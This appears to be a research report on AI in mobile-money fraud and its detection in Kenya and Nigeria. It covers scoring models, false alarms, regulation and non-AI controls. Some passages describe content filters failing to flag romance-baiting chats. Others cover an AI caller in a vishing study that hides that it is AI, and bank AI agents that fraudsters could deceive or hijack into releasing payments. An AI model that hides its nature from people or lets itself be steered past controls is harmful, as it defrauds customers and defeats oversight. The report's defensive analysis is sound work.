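AI companies can see some misuse directly. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks and that Anthropic has described similar work. These reports are solid evidence that criminals use the models, but they cover only what each company detects on its own service, and "malicious networks" is a wider category than fraud. They also contain little information about how much money anyone lost.

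These companies may entirely miss fraud that looks like friendship. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged almost 98% of simulated tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands. The romance-baiting conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, so they contained little for a filter to flag.

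### Is AI hidden inside "social engineering"?

Official fraud breakdowns in Kenya and Nigeria have no category for AI. Kenya's sort fraud by channel or scheme, and EconoTimes reports that Oiwoh of NIBSS named social engineering, phishing, SIM swaps and compromised accounts as the methods used in Nigeria.

Fraudsters may be using AI even though the statistics have no category for it, because these labels describe how the victim lost the money, and AI can be used in any of these frauds. If a gang used ChatGPT to write to a trader in Lagos and she sent it money, her bank would record social engineering. If someone in Kenya joined an investment scheme after watching a fake video, an investigator there would record an investment scam. Neither victim may know that AI was involved, since people struggle to recognize it even when researchers ask them to. Recent insiders all used ChatGPT, so African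 fraudsters, who can use the same free tools, are also unlikely to have ignored it.

But there are good reasons to doubt that AI accounts for much of the money stolen. Much of the social engineering against M-Pesa customers happens in person, and Nigeria's social engineering cases have become fewer and larger, which doesn't look like mass automation. Insiders, who are behind some of the biggest thefts, already have the access that an outsider would need AI to get by deception.

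US figures provide a rough benchmark. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported AI-related complaints separately for the first time. PPC Land reports that 22,364 of about 1.01 million complaints (2.2%) referred to AI, with losses of $893 million out of $20.9 billion (4.3%). The count includes only complaints that mentioned AI, and the FBI has said it may be too low. It could also include people who wrongly blamed AI for an ordinary scam.

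If AI's share of Nigeria's 2025 fraud losses matched the American share, it would account for about ₦1.1 billion of the ₦25.85 billion. Even five times that share would be ₦5.5 billion, less than a fifth of the single insider theft that distorted the 2024 total. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in Nigeria's national figures.

Fraudsters in both countries therefore probably use AI often, but AI probably doesn't yet account for most of what they steal. If a scammer uses a chatbot to correct his spelling, but his old message would have worked on the same victim, AI has added nothing to the loss. Investment scams with fake videos are the most likely exception, and they are also the frauds most likely to be counted as something other than mobile money fraud.

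This judgment rests on records that end in 2025 or early 2026, when trafficked labor was still cheaper than software for long conversations. If AI becomes cheaper, as Gressel and colleagues expect, fraud could change quickly, and the existing categories would not show that AI was the cause.

### What records would settle the question

The easiest improvement would be to ask each victim, as the FBI does, whether AI seemed to be involved. The form should separate confirmed evidence, such as a recording that an expert has examined, from the victim's suspicion. It should also distinguish "no sign of AI" from "nobody checked," so that a blank isn't mistaken for evidence that AI was absent.

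Banks and police should also record how the fraudster first made contact and in what language. A theft that began with a stranger at a kiosk almost certainly didn't depend on a chatbot, so counting the cases that began in person would give an upper limit on the share that used automated conversation. A rise in scams in smaller languages would fit the prediction that AI translation lets fraudsters reach new groups of victims, especially if the money went abroad.

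NIBSS could learn more from a careful sample than from a new box on every form. If investigators chose 400 of the social engineering cases from 2025 at random, collected the messages and call recordings, and interviewed the victims, they could estimate AI's share to within about two percentage points if it were near the American figure, or five points if it were near half. They could also estimate how many of these cases were really insider thefts. Some victims may have deleted their recordings, so banks would need to ask for them when the complaint came in.

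Identity-verification companies could publish how many deepfakes they detect and how many checks they run, rather than just the growth rate in detections. Banks could also report how many mule accounts they traced to a forged face, which would reveal some of the forgeries that got through.

None of this would show how much AI adds to a fraudster's success, which requires a comparison with people running the same scam. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) shows how to run part of this test safely. The researchers gave volunteers made-up personal details to protect and warned each group more strongly than the last about sharing information with strangers. An AI system then phoned the volunteers without revealing that it was AI. Researchers in Nairobi or Lagos could repeat the experiment in Swahili or Nigerian Pidgin and add human callers for comparison.

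## How much does AI help defenders detect fraud?

M-Pesa handles about 127 million payments a day, so software has to check almost all of them. Machine learning lets a provider weigh many more details of each payment than staff or simple rules could. But fraud is so rare that most of the customers that even an accurate model flags are honest. Companies in Kenya and Nigeria also publish too little to show how well their models work.

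### How a payment gets a score

Suppose a trader in Lagos usually sends ₦5,000 to ₦20,000 at a time to the same dozen suppliers, always during the day. One afternoon, her phone number moves to a new SIM. That night, someone using her account tries to send ₦180,000 to an account she has never paid.

Before a payment leaves a customer's account, the bank's fraud-scoring model uses the amount, time and recipient, along with details such as the customer's usual payments, the phone in use and the date of the last SIM change. Developers train the model on past payments known to be fraudulent or legitimate, to find combinations of details that were more common in fraud. Honest customers also replace SIMs, pay new suppliers and send money at night, but few do all three at once.

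Suppose the model gives the payment a score of 0.04, which means that about four in every hundred similar payments turned out to be fraudulent. The bank compares the score with thresholds its managers have chosen. It might let a payment through below 0.01, hold it for confirmation between 0.01 and 0.3, and block it above that. The amount should matter too. A 4% chance of losing ₦180,000 is an expected loss of ₦7,200, but the same score on a ₦2,000 payment means an expected loss of ₦80, which doesn't justify a phone call.

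The bank finds out later whether the score was right. If the trader complains, an investigator labels the payment as fraud. If nobody complains for some weeks, the bank labels it as honest. These labels, including any wrong ones, help train the next version of the model. A theft that the victim never reports is labeled honest, so the next model will tend to give similar thefts a lower score.

### 180 false alarms for each fraud caught

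Nigerian institutions reported 67,518 frauds in 2025, and the country's main instant payment system carried nearly 11 billion transfers in 2024. A model that caught 90% of those frauds and wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest payments would catch about 60,800 frauds and raise about 11 million false alarms, or about 180 for each fraud caught.

The two counts cover different things. The 67,518 cases come from all channels and include card theft (17%) and robbery (11%), and many of those thefts and robberies never involved an instant transfer. If none of them did, the ratio would be about 250 to one. But the official count misses many frauds, and including them would lower the ratio. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports fraud in about one in 10,000 payments, compared with one in 163,000 on the Nigerian counts. The table shows how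 the result changes for a model that always catches 90% of fraud.

| Case | Frauds among payments | Honest payments flagged | False alarms per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian counts | 1 in 163,000 | 0.1% | 181 |
| Ten times as many frauds as reported | 1 in 16,300 | 0.1% | 18 |
| Irish fraud rate | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 11 |
| Nigerian counts, better model | 1 in 163,000 | 0.01% | 18 |

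Even with the better model, about 95% of alarms would be false. A provider can't treat an alarm as proof of fraud, so the model's usefulness depends on how cheaply the provider can check each one.

If the model in the first row stopped 90% of Nigeria's 2025 fraud losses, it would save ₦23.3 billion, or about ₦2,100 ($1.50) for each of its 11 million false alarms. An automatic message asking the customer to confirm costs far less than that, but a call from an analyst might not. After a SIM swap, the message would go to the fraudster, so the bank would do better to hold the payment for a few hours, until the real customer notices that her phone has lost service.

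### Who bears the false alarms

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a customer who makes one payment a day would have an honest payment flagged about once every three years, and an agent who handles 100 transactions a day would have one flagged every ten days. For a poor customer, a held payment may be the bus fare home or the money for a prescription. A held transfer can also leave an agent without the cash to serve the next customer, and an agent who loses business this way has a reason to avoid the provider's checks.

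These errors probably affect poorer customers more. *Kenya's fintech sector turns to AI to spot and stop fraud* (Lawi, 2025) reports a warning from the card network Mastercard that models trained on European or North American spending can wrongly flag Africans, because many have seasonal incomes, share phones or borrow informally. A farmer who is paid once a year and withdraws the money the same day can look like the owner of a mule account, and five relatives who share a phone can look like a gang running five accounts. Mastercard has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells fraud detection trained on African data, but the explanation is plausible.

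Frequent false alarms can also weaken the system. *Enhancing Customer Contact Efficiency with Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which deals with credit cards, warns that they lead to complaints and lost trust, which may cause banks to lose customers. Mobile money customers who lose trust can go back to cash.

### Why models get worse

Fraud can change faster than a provider can retrain its model. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which presents a fraud detector built on a large language model, uses nine weeks of records from a working payment system. Confirmed frauds stayed between 38 and 90 a week for seven weeks, jumped to 235 in the eighth, and fell to 103 in the ninth. If a new fraud method caused the jump, a provider that retrained its model monthly might have faced the whole burst with a model trained before it began.

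The labels also arrive late. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge how well a fraud model has worked. The provider can start learning from complaints that come in within days, but in the meantime it can't tell undiscovered thefts from honest payments. Software can estimate a model's performance without labels, but its estimates tend to be too high when the fraud itself has changed.

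*When to Retrain* (2026) points out that an old fraud model keeps deciding on payments until its replacement goes live. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a risk system for online shopping that starts retraining when its main performance measure, averaged over a week, drops by 5%. After one retraining, performance took about seven days to recover, and the improvement depended on experts labeling new cases.

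*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured the decay by training a detector on the earliest 60% of a public set of card transactions and testing it on four later periods. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first of these periods to 0.20 in the last. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector catches most fraud and most of its alarms are right. Retraining raised F1 by 6% to 10% but didn't stop the decline.

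But this detector looks for unusual payments without using fraud labels, and it was weak from the start. Ozechi also trained a model on labeled frauds from the same data, and that model showed no significant decline over the same four periods. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unusual payments are a poor and unstable guide to fraud than that all fraud models decay quickly. It also can't show how fast fraudsters would adapt to a model that blocked them, because it used past transactions.

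Models that adjust continuously may recover sooner. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a method that continually adjusts the weight a live system gives to each of several fraud detectors. Fraud losses fell visibly after the method was introduced, although a before-and-after chart can't rule out other causes. In a simulation where the best detector suddenly became useless, losses jumped under every method and recovered only under those that adjusted. A fraudster with a new technique would still profit until the system caught up.

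### When the customer makes the payment

Account takeover often leaves clues such as a new SIM, an unfamiliar phone or an unusual location, but Satyam and colleagues note that authorized push payment (APP) fraud usually leaves none of these.

*How M-PESA has tackled fraud, security worries* (Kipkemoi, 2025) describes a man who appeared in court accused of taking KES 42,700 from an M-Pesa agent by pretending to withdraw cash, claiming that the money had gone to the wrong number, and talking her through a "correction" that sent him her entire float. A fraud-scoring model would have had little evidence of fraud, because the payment came from her own till with the right PIN and agents often move large sums.

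Asking for confirmation doesn't help much either. A customer who believes she is fixing a mistake or saving a relative will confirm the payment, and the fraudster may be on the phone telling her to ignore the warning. The bank must then either overrule its customer or let the payment go through. Fraud labels are also less reliable, because a bank that considers the payment the customer's mistake may not record it as fraud.

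The best remaining clues concern the recipient. An account that opened last week, receives money from twenty strangers and forwards it within minutes is suspicious even if every sender looks normal. Safaricom can often see those clues itself, but in Nigeria a bank other than the sender's tends to have that information.

### What institutions could learn from each other's data

Fraudsters can also hide a large theft by spreading it across banks. Panth and Nigam (2026), in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, explain that a gang can split one large transfer into hundreds of small ones at a dozen banks, none of which sees enough to be suspicious. They say European and Californian privacy laws prevent banks from pooling their records. Nigeria has a more basic problem, since many institutions don't file the fraud reports the CBN already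 requires.

Federated learning is a way around the privacy problem because customer records never leave the bank. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model's settings to a central computer, which combines them and returns the improved model.

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) tested federated training, in which banks train a shared model without pooling their records. They simulated five banks, each facing a different mix of frauds. Models trained on one bank's data reached an average F1 of 0.643, compared with 0.903 for federated training and 0.925 for training on all the banks' pooled records. Most of the gain from federated training came from frauds that a bank had never encountered itself. In a longer training run, the federated model reached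 0.920, but adding random noise to protect customers' privacy lowered this to 0.879 with moderate protection and 0.791 with strong protection.

These results are probably much better than real banks would get. All the payments were synthetic, and the frauds followed fixed rules, with no fraudsters adapting to the model. About one payment in 180 was fraudulent, roughly 900 times the rate in Nigeria's counts. At that rate, the example model from the table would raise only one false alarm for every five frauds caught. The researchers also assumed that every participant was honest, which is a big assumption in Nigeria, where a single insider theft accounted for more than half of one year's fraud losses.

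*HybridFL* (2026) tested a harder case, in which about one payment in 900 was fraudulent. A model that combined payment records with account details held by other institutions did substantially better than one using payment records alone. This supports the idea that the recipient's bank holds much of the useful evidence. However, fraud in this test was still about 180 times as common as in the Nigerian counts.

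Nigeria has an advantage because NIBSS carries transfers between institutions and can see patterns that no single bank can. It runs an industry fraud desk called HAWK, according to the Central Bank of Nigeria's *Shaping the Future of Fintech in Nigeria* (2025). But industry participants at a workshop for that report still asked for a single live list of fraudulent accounts and mandatory sharing of fraud information in near real time. Such a list would be useful even without machine learning, and the reports needed to build it would make a shared fraud detection model much stronger.

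### What companies claim and what the CBN requires

Safaricom's chief executive, Peter Ndegwa, says the company uses AI models to block frauds, from identity theft to social engineering, before they happen. Kipkemoi reports that another model identifies areas where fraud is likely, so that Safaricom can warn customers there. Those warnings could help against in-person scams, which a model that looks only at the payment would often miss. Safaricom also asks people to report scam calls even when they haven't lost money, which gives it labeled examples of failed attempts.

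Safaricom has not said publicly what share of fraud these models catch or how many honest payments they stop. Its reported 87% reduction in fraud doesn't show how much the models helped, because tighter controls on SIM swaps and other changes may also have contributed.

The most quoted figure for Nigeria is that 87.5% of fintech companies use AI to detect fraud. Techpoint Africa describes this as active deployment, but the Central Bank of Nigeria's survey asked whether companies were "using or exploring" AI. The published percentages are also almost all multiples of 12.5, which suggests that only eight companies answered and seven chose fraud detection. The survey shows that fintech companies are interested in the technology, but not how many rely on it or whether it works.

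ITEdgeNews' *CBN Pushes AI-Driven Fraud Control Across Nigeria's Financial System* reports that the Central Bank of Nigeria's (CBN) Payments System Vision 2028 requires banks, fintech companies and mobile money operators to monitor transactions in real time with AI-powered anti-money-laundering systems, and that separate standards set a deadline for these systems. The plan also includes a national platform for sharing fraud information. Nairametrics reports that the Nigeria Inter-Bank Settlement System (NIBSS) is working with the CBN on its own AI monitoring tools.

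The mandate could help with mule accounts at small institutions, which have had less money to spend on detection. But a small microfinance bank could install the software and still ignore its alarms, or lack the staff to deal with them. In the CBN's survey, companies named a shortage of technical talent and unclear rules as the main obstacles to using more AI, and half wanted better data or infrastructure.

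Banks publish some results, but these don't isolate the effect of AI. TechCabal reports that electronic fraud cases at Access fell by 48% to 5,931 in 2025. Better fraud scoring could explain the drop, but so could tighter transfer limits or a change in which cases the bank counts.

Providers could make such claims testable by publishing yearly figures on the number of payments they flagged, the share that proved fraudulent, the value of the fraud they missed and how long they held honest customers' money. A detection rate alone means little, because a model that flagged every payment would catch all the fraud. Publishing these figures wouldn't reveal which details trigger an alarm.

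### AI agents that talk to scammers

Defenders can also use AI to get information that never appears in payment records. In scambaiting, an AI poses as a victim until the scammer reveals where to send the money.

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluates a system that a company used for five months against real email scammers. The system contacted 2,638 scam addresses, and 48.7% replied. In about 32% of the conversations that followed, the scammer revealed payment details such as a mule account, for a total of about 410 disclosures, or 16% of the addresses contacted.

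This is strong evidence that AI can get fraudsters to reveal mule accounts, but it doesn't show how many victims this protected. The company passed the information to financial institutions, but the disclosure rate doesn't measure how many accounts the institutions closed or how quickly fraudsters replaced them. People also reviewed every message before it was sent, about 23 messages for each disclosure.

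In a November 2026 model by Satyam and colleagues, where the scammer is also an AI agent, scamming becomes unprofitable when decoys make up roughly 55% to 60% of the people a scammer contacts. Defenders learn of the most mule accounts when the share of decoys is about 45%, because above that scammers become suspicious and abandon more conversations. The model uses some starting values from the email study, so it isn't independent confirmation of that study.

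Reaching that share would be very hard if scammers call numbers at random. With about 40 million M-Pesa customers, defenders would need around 55 million decoys to make up 58% of the numbers a scammer might dial. They could get closer by putting decoy numbers on the lists that fraudsters buy. Far fewer decoys could still expose mule accounts, though a fraudster who wants a PIN doesn't need to reveal a mule account.

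The model's finding that decoys come out ahead when both sides improve at the same pace is weaker than it looks. The share of decoy conversations that expose a mule account rises from 22.9% to 36.7%, but the comparison favors the defender because the decoys' skill setting is higher than the scammer's at every step, ending at 0.75 against 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1. The scammer's average earnings per contact also rise slightly. The simulated scammers start with 50 mule accounts that they can't replace, whereas real gangs can recruit more. The researchers present their results as evidence about incentives, not as forecasts.

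### AI agents inside banks

An AI agent could also investigate alarms from a fraud-scoring model, which would make millions of false alarms easier to handle. It would need access to customer records and perhaps the power to release payments. An agent with that power could cause the same losses as a dishonest employee if a fraudster deceived or took control of it.

CBN officials raised this kind of risk on November 18, 2026. Rakiya Yusuf, who supervises payment systems, said banks shouldn't give AI "more access, authority, or autonomy than the implementing institutions can safely manage," according to EconoTimes' *CBN Officials Urge Nigerian Banks to Limit AI-Agent Access* (2026), which relies on BusinessDay's account. She called for human oversight, tighter access controls and tests of how well systems withstand attack. In September, allAfrica reported her warning that a weakness at one bank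 or technology supplier could spread to others. THISDAYLIVE's *CBN, Stakeholders Harp on Collaboration to Drive Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that NIBSS has also told institutions to manage the risks of connecting AI to their systems. Neither the EconoTimes nor the THISDAYLIVE article describes an AI agent that has caused a loss at a Nigerian bank.

A bank could let an AI agent hold payments but require a person to release them. If the agent holds an honest payment by mistake, the bank can send it later, but money released to a thief may be gone for good. Requiring a person would be expensive, because most held payments are honest and staff would have to release each one. A cheaper rule would let the agent release payments up to a small daily total per recipient, which would limit what a fraudster could gain by deceiving it.

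## Which defenses have worked without AI?

A bank can limit what a fraudster can do with a stolen card, password or phone number, however convincing the fraudster's story was. Nigeria did this with bank cards more than fifteen years ago and applied the same idea to instant payments in July 2026.

### Chip cards and the fall in losses after 2014

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a copied card works as well as the original. A chip uses a secret key that never leaves the card to produce a new code for each payment, so a thief can't use a recording of one payment to make another. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Extension of Timeline for Migration from Magnetic Stripe to Chip+PIN/EMV* (2009) gave banks until April 2009, a year longer than planned, to stop issuing stripe-only cards. Customers could keep their old cards until they expired.

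In June 2013 Chidi Umeano, a CBN official, said card fraud had fallen by over 90% but gave no case numbers, according to ITWeb's *Nigeria card fraud levels fall over 90%* (2013). BusinessDay reports a CBN figure of over 96%, and Nigeria CommunicationsWeek's *ATM Fraud Records Significant Reduction* gives 98.5% for cash machines alone. The exact size of the drop is unknown without the underlying counts, but a very large fall in copied cards is plausible because the chip directly blocks copying.

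In January 2026 Philip Ikeazor, a deputy governor of the Central Bank of Nigeria, said chip cards had "virtually eliminated" card cloning at cash machines, allAfrica reported. He also credited chip cards and mandatory two-factor authentication with the fall in electronic fraud losses between 2014 and 2017. Two-factor authentication requires two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a device the customer holds.

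Losses fell. The table uses NIBSS figures from Realnews' *Nigerian banks lose N12.30bn to fraud in 4 years* (2018) and BusinessDay. The 2017 loss is the four-year total minus the losses for the other three years.

| Year | Cases | Loss | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,461 | ₦6.22 billion | ₦4.26 million |
| 2015 | 10,743 | ₦2.26 billion | ₦210,000 |
| 2016 | 19,531 | ₦2.19 billion | ₦112,000 |
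| 2017 | 25,043 | ₦1.63 billion | ₦65,000 |

The timing of the fall doesn't fit the claim that chip cards caused it. About 86% of the fall came between 2014 and 2015. By then, banks had been issuing chip cards for years, and the CBN had already announced most of the benefit.

Two-factor authentication is a better candidate for a defense that worked. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Circular on the Review of Operations of the NIBSS Instant Payment* (2014) set daily limits on online transfers according to how well the customer had secured them, and introduced devices and apps that generate one-time codes. The CBN's *Circular on Implementation of two Factor Authentication for Internal Banking Processes* (2015) was aimed at insiders, and required one employee to enter a transaction and another to approve it. Banks had until the end of 2015 to comply. The CBN also wanted every bank customer to have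 a Bank Verification Number (BVN) by June 2015, so the effects of these measures can't be separated.

Reported cases rose sevenfold from 2014 to 2015, so banks almost certainly reported only their larger thefts in 2014, which also makes the two years harder to compare. From July 2015 the Central Bank of Nigeria (2015) required every institution to run a fraud desk, with NIBSS coordinating them. Better reporting should have raised the recorded losses, so the fall in large thefts was probably real. But 2014 had so few reported cases that a handful of huge thefts could have inflated that year's total.

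Card cloning also continued. Standard Chartered told its Nigerian customers that it had disabled the magnetic stripes on their cards on October 25, 2015, because fraud with cloned stripes was increasing and the CBN had ordered all banks to act. The newer chip cards still had a stripe, so criminals could still use a copied stripe at any machine that accepted one.

Fraud then grew elsewhere. Cash machines still accounted for the largest losses in 2017, at ₦498 million, but mobile fraud was the only type growing, according to NIBSS figures in The Eagle Online. NIBSS expected mobile fraud to overtake cash machine fraud by 2020. By 2022 mobile losses were seven times as large.

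The evidence on two-factor authentication is better in Europe. Chang, Duflos and Chalwe-Mulenga (2026) reviewed anti-fraud measures in *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance*, written for CGAP, a financial inclusion research group linked to the World Bank. They report that the value of fraudulent remote card payments fell by 40% to 60% as the European Union introduced its two-factor requirement in 2020 and 2021. Card fraud rates are ten times higher when one party to the payment is outside the area where the rule applies. Part of that gap would exist anyway, because cross-border payments are riskier.

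### The rules of July 2026

The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Additional Functionalities for Instant Payment* (2026), a circular to banks, fintech companies and other payment providers, took effect on July 1, 2026. It includes device binding, which limits an account's app to one phone at a time, and a ₦20,000 ($15) limit on payments for 24 hours after a customer activates the app.

A fraudster may persuade a customer to give him her password and a one-time code, then activate her banking app on his phone. Her own app stops working, which may alert her. He can send only small sums until the next day, and she may have called the bank by then. The average loss to social engineering in Nigeria in 2025 was about ₦560,000, so a customer who reacts within the day could avoid 96% of a loss that size.

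The circular doesn't make clear whether the ₦20,000 limit applies to each payment or to the day's total. If it applies to each payment, a fraudster could take ₦400,000 in twenty payments, slightly more than the average loss per fraud case in 2025. Banks can close this gap because the CBN lets them set stricter limits.

Customers can also switch off instant transfers for as long as they like, though the service is on by default. The table compares the main rules.

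| Rule | What it blocks | What it can't stop | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device binding | Running a victim's app on a second phone | Payments the victim makes herself | A couple or shop can't use one account's app on two phones |
| ₦20,000 limit for 24 hours | Emptying an account right after taking it over | Fraud on a phone activated earlier | A day of small payments after replacing a phone |
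| Liveness check and live BVN or NIN validation | Opening mule accounts online under false identities | Recruits who use their own faces | Failed scans and database outages |
| Switching off instant transfers | Online transfers out of the account, including those a victim would make | Card fraud, or a customer talked into switching them back on | A visit to the bank for each transfer |

For a new account, the 24-hour limit covers money coming in as well as going out, so a gang can't open a mule account and immediately use it to receive a large stolen sum. But the gang can open the account a day early, or rent one that has existed for years.

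The biggest gap is internet banking, the channel where fraud costs Nigerians most. The device and payment limits apply only to mobile apps. A customer who logs in to internet banking on a new device must pass an extra authentication check, but can then send large sums immediately. USSD is also outside both limits, so an older route into the account remains open, as with the magnetic stripe.

The circular also requires institutions to monitor incoming and outgoing money for signs of fraud. This rule covers internet banking, but it depends on institutions detecting the fraud.

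The limit is a real inconvenience to customers, since the average Nigerian instant transfer in 2024 was about ₦97,000, nearly five times as much. Someone whose phone is stolen the day before the rent is due may have to go to a branch to pay it. Businesses face delays too, and SCP Law's *Device Binding and Transaction Caps* advises them to allow for the limit in contracts that depend on prompt payment, in case the payer has just changed phones.

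There is little early evidence. In August 2026 SCP Law saw no sign of system-wide disruption but warned of unresolved problems for households that share devices, and it gave no loss figures. NIBSS announced its 2025 totals in January 2026, so the first national results may come in early 2027. They will combine six months under the old rules with six under the new ones. Comparing thefts from newly activated apps before and after July would be more useful than the total.

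Quarterly figures could also mislead. TechCabal's *CBN mandates liveness checks and device limits to fight digital banking fraud* (2026) cites a 603% rise in bank fraud losses in the first quarter of 2025, to ₦3.29 billion. Losses in the same quarter of 2024 were therefore only about ₦470 million, so a few large thefts could account for the jump.

### Watchlists and a single change of phone number

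NIBSS has linked its portal of people involved in fraud with the CBN's database and other industry watchlists, and banks can check a customer's identity against them in real time. allAfrica reports that the portal has listed about 3,417 people since 2019. Institutions reported more than 560,000 fraud cases between 2020 and 2025, or about 164 for each person listed. Some people commit many frauds, but most fraudsters are probably missing from the list. A gang can also recruit people with clean records.

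Since May 1, 2026, the Central Bank of Nigeria's *Addendum to the Revised Regulatory Framework for Bank Verification Number Operations* (2026) has also required institutions to keep a temporary watchlist. When an institution reports a suspicious transaction, the BVN involved can stay on the list for up to 24 hours while someone contacts its owner. Because a BVN covers all of a person's accounts, a report from one bank could help another spot the same mule.

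SCP Law describes the 24 hours as time to investigate before a flagged transfer goes through, but the addendum doesn't require banks to hold the money. If a bank doesn't hold it, a mule could empty the account while the bank tries to reach him. The time limit does keep honest customers from staying under suspicion indefinitely because of a mistaken report.

The same addendum allows customers to change the phone number linked to their BVN only once. This limit stops a fraudster from changing the number repeatedly, but it doesn't prevent the first change. If a fraudster uses up the only change, the wording gives the victim no way to restore her number. The limit also doesn't prevent SIM swaps, which leave the number unchanged.

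The rule could also create a risk, because phone operators reissue numbers that fall out of use. If a customer has already used her one change and then loses her number, her bank's messages could go to a stranger. SCP Law lists such customers among the unresolved problems. A waiting period before each change, with a warning sent to the old number, would give a victim time to object while still letting customers change their number more than once.

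### Delays, locks and name checks elsewhere

Chang and colleagues identified more than 120 anti-fraud measures and presented the 56 for which they found evidence of success. The review therefore omits failures, and many of its results come from companies that sell the tools. The researchers advise readers to cross-check the figures.

Malaysia's rules are the closest to Nigeria's. Its central bank combined a one-device rule with a 12-hour wait after a customer registers a new device or raises a payment limit. Customers can also suspend their digital banking immediately with a "kill switch," and need a branch visit or stricter identity checks to restore it. Unauthorized transactions involving malware and phishing fell by 52% in 2024. The measures came as a package, so the fall doesn't show how much the delay contributed. The figure also covers only unauthorized payments, and some fraudsters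 may have switched to persuading victims to make payments themselves.

Singapore lets customers lock part of their savings so that nobody can move the money online. Customers must visit a branch or cash machine to unlock it. By mid-2025 about 370,000 people had locked more than S$30 billion, an average of about S$81,000 each. Optional protection seems to appeal most to people with large savings, so giving Nigerians the right to switch off transfers may do little for poorer customers who need to make payments every day.

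Name checks are one of the few controls that can help against APP fraud. Before a transfer, the bank compares the name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch. The Dutch bank Rabobank reported a 70% drop in invoice fraud within nine months of introducing the check. In invoice fraud, criminals replace the account details on a genuine bill with their own. A fraudster can get around the warning by explaining why the account has a different name. Customers may also learn to ignore the warnings, because nicknames and joint accounts set off false ones.

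Scams can fall in one channel while rising overall, as they did in Singapore. In 2023 the country required organizations to register the names they send texts under, and phones began to mark messages from unregistered names as likely scams. Text message scams fell from 2,625 cases in 2022 to 1,285 in 2024, but total scam cases rose by 10.6% in 2024.

### Does teaching customers reduce losses?

The effect of warning campaigns is hard to isolate because they usually run alongside other measures. A randomized trial in Uganda avoided this problem. The research organization Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) and the education company Viamo made a series of audio stories for customers of the phone network Airtel. Listeners chose what a character should do, such as whether to share a PIN, and heard the consequences. The stories needed no internet connection or smartphone.

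According to Chang and colleagues, 5.7% of customers who received the lessons reported losing money to fraud over six months, compared with 7.1% of those who did not. That is a fall of about a fifth, or one fewer victim for every 71 people who received the lessons. Among women, the share fell from 8.3% to 5.7%, or one fewer victim for every 38. If half the participants were women, the rate among men hardly changed, from about 5.9% to 5.7%.

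This is better evidence than most fraud campaigns have, but IPA helped create the lessons it evaluated, and the losses are self-reported. Someone who has just taken a course on avoiding fraud may be embarrassed to admit falling for it. A trial would also need nearly 10,000 people to reliably detect an effect this small. The benefit may fade as people forget the lessons.

If the same fall occurred among M-Pesa's roughly 40 million customers, about 560,000 fewer people would lose money every six months. That would be a large benefit for a cheap program, but the effect in Kenya could differ because Kenyans may face different scams and already hear warnings from Safaricom.

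An earlier audio campaign, Hey Sister!, reported much larger changes in what people said they would do. In Ghana, Malawi and Uganda, the share of women who said they would refuse to share their PIN rose from 21% to 70%. The Ugandan trial suggests that losses may change much less than people's answers do.

The content of the lessons will matter more as AI improves. Advice to look for bad spelling or a strange accent becomes useless once AI generates the message. "Never share your PIN" still works, because it doesn't require the customer to judge whether the caller is genuine.

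### Which controls survive better deception?

When deception is easy, a control becomes more valuable only if a deceived customer can't easily bypass it. For example, a chip's secret key protects better against phone scams than a one-time code, because the customer can't read the key out to the scammer.

Nigeria's switch for instant transfers is vulnerable in this way, because the customer can turn it back on at any time by proving her identity. A caller who could persuade her to send money could probably persuade her to turn it on first. Singapore's lock is stronger because customers have to leave home to open it, which gives them time to think or talk to someone else. Nigerian customers can also raise their payment limits as soon as the bank has checked the request, whereas customers in Malaysia have to wait 12 hours.

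Payment limits help even when a scam succeeds, but better persuasion can partly overcome them. In the earlier profit model, a ₦20,000 limit made the scam lose money. If AI doubled the share of people who paid, the scam would make ₦6 per contact despite the limit.

Such controls probably deserve priority over better detection for preventing account takeover. A customer who replaces her phone every three years spends about one day in 1,100 under the ₦20,000 limit. That is close to the 0.1% false-alarm rate of the example fraud-scoring model, but she knows when the limit will apply and can plan for it. The limit also applies to every newly activated app, so a fraudster can't avoid it by behaving like an ordinary customer. Similarly, a persuasive caller can't make a new SIM look old in Safaricom's record of recent SIM changes.

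Limiting every payment to ₦20,000 to prevent APP fraud would stop much of Nigeria's ordinary commerce, so banks have to pick out the suspicious payments instead. If fraudsters respond to the new rules by persuading customers to pay them directly, banks will also need better detection, particularly of the accounts that receive the money.

AI threatens liveness checks most directly. Chang and colleagues distinguish active checks, which ask the person to blink, nod or smile, from passive checks, which look for physical cues in an image or video without asking the person to do anything. Active checks should weaken first because face-swapping software can copy a requested movement. Passive checks are harder to fool because the attacker doesn't know which cues the software examines, though an attacker who can try many times may learn them.

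The live BVN or NIN check makes forgery harder because a wholly invented person shouldn't match any record. The forger has to imitate someone real, using that person's details and photograph. Criminals already sell such details, and a victim can't change her face the way she can change a stolen PIN.

Reported results from liveness checks have been good. Nigeria's Wema Bank cut fraud from SIM swaps and phishing by 89% in early 2024 after adding face checks to its app, and the payment company Paga reported 40% less identity fraud after adopting checks from Smile ID. Vietnam required live face scans for many high-risk transactions in 2024. By August 2025, fraud and theft cases involving individuals had fallen 59% and mule accounts 52%, although Vietnam had also closed nearly 86 million dormant or fraudulent accounts.

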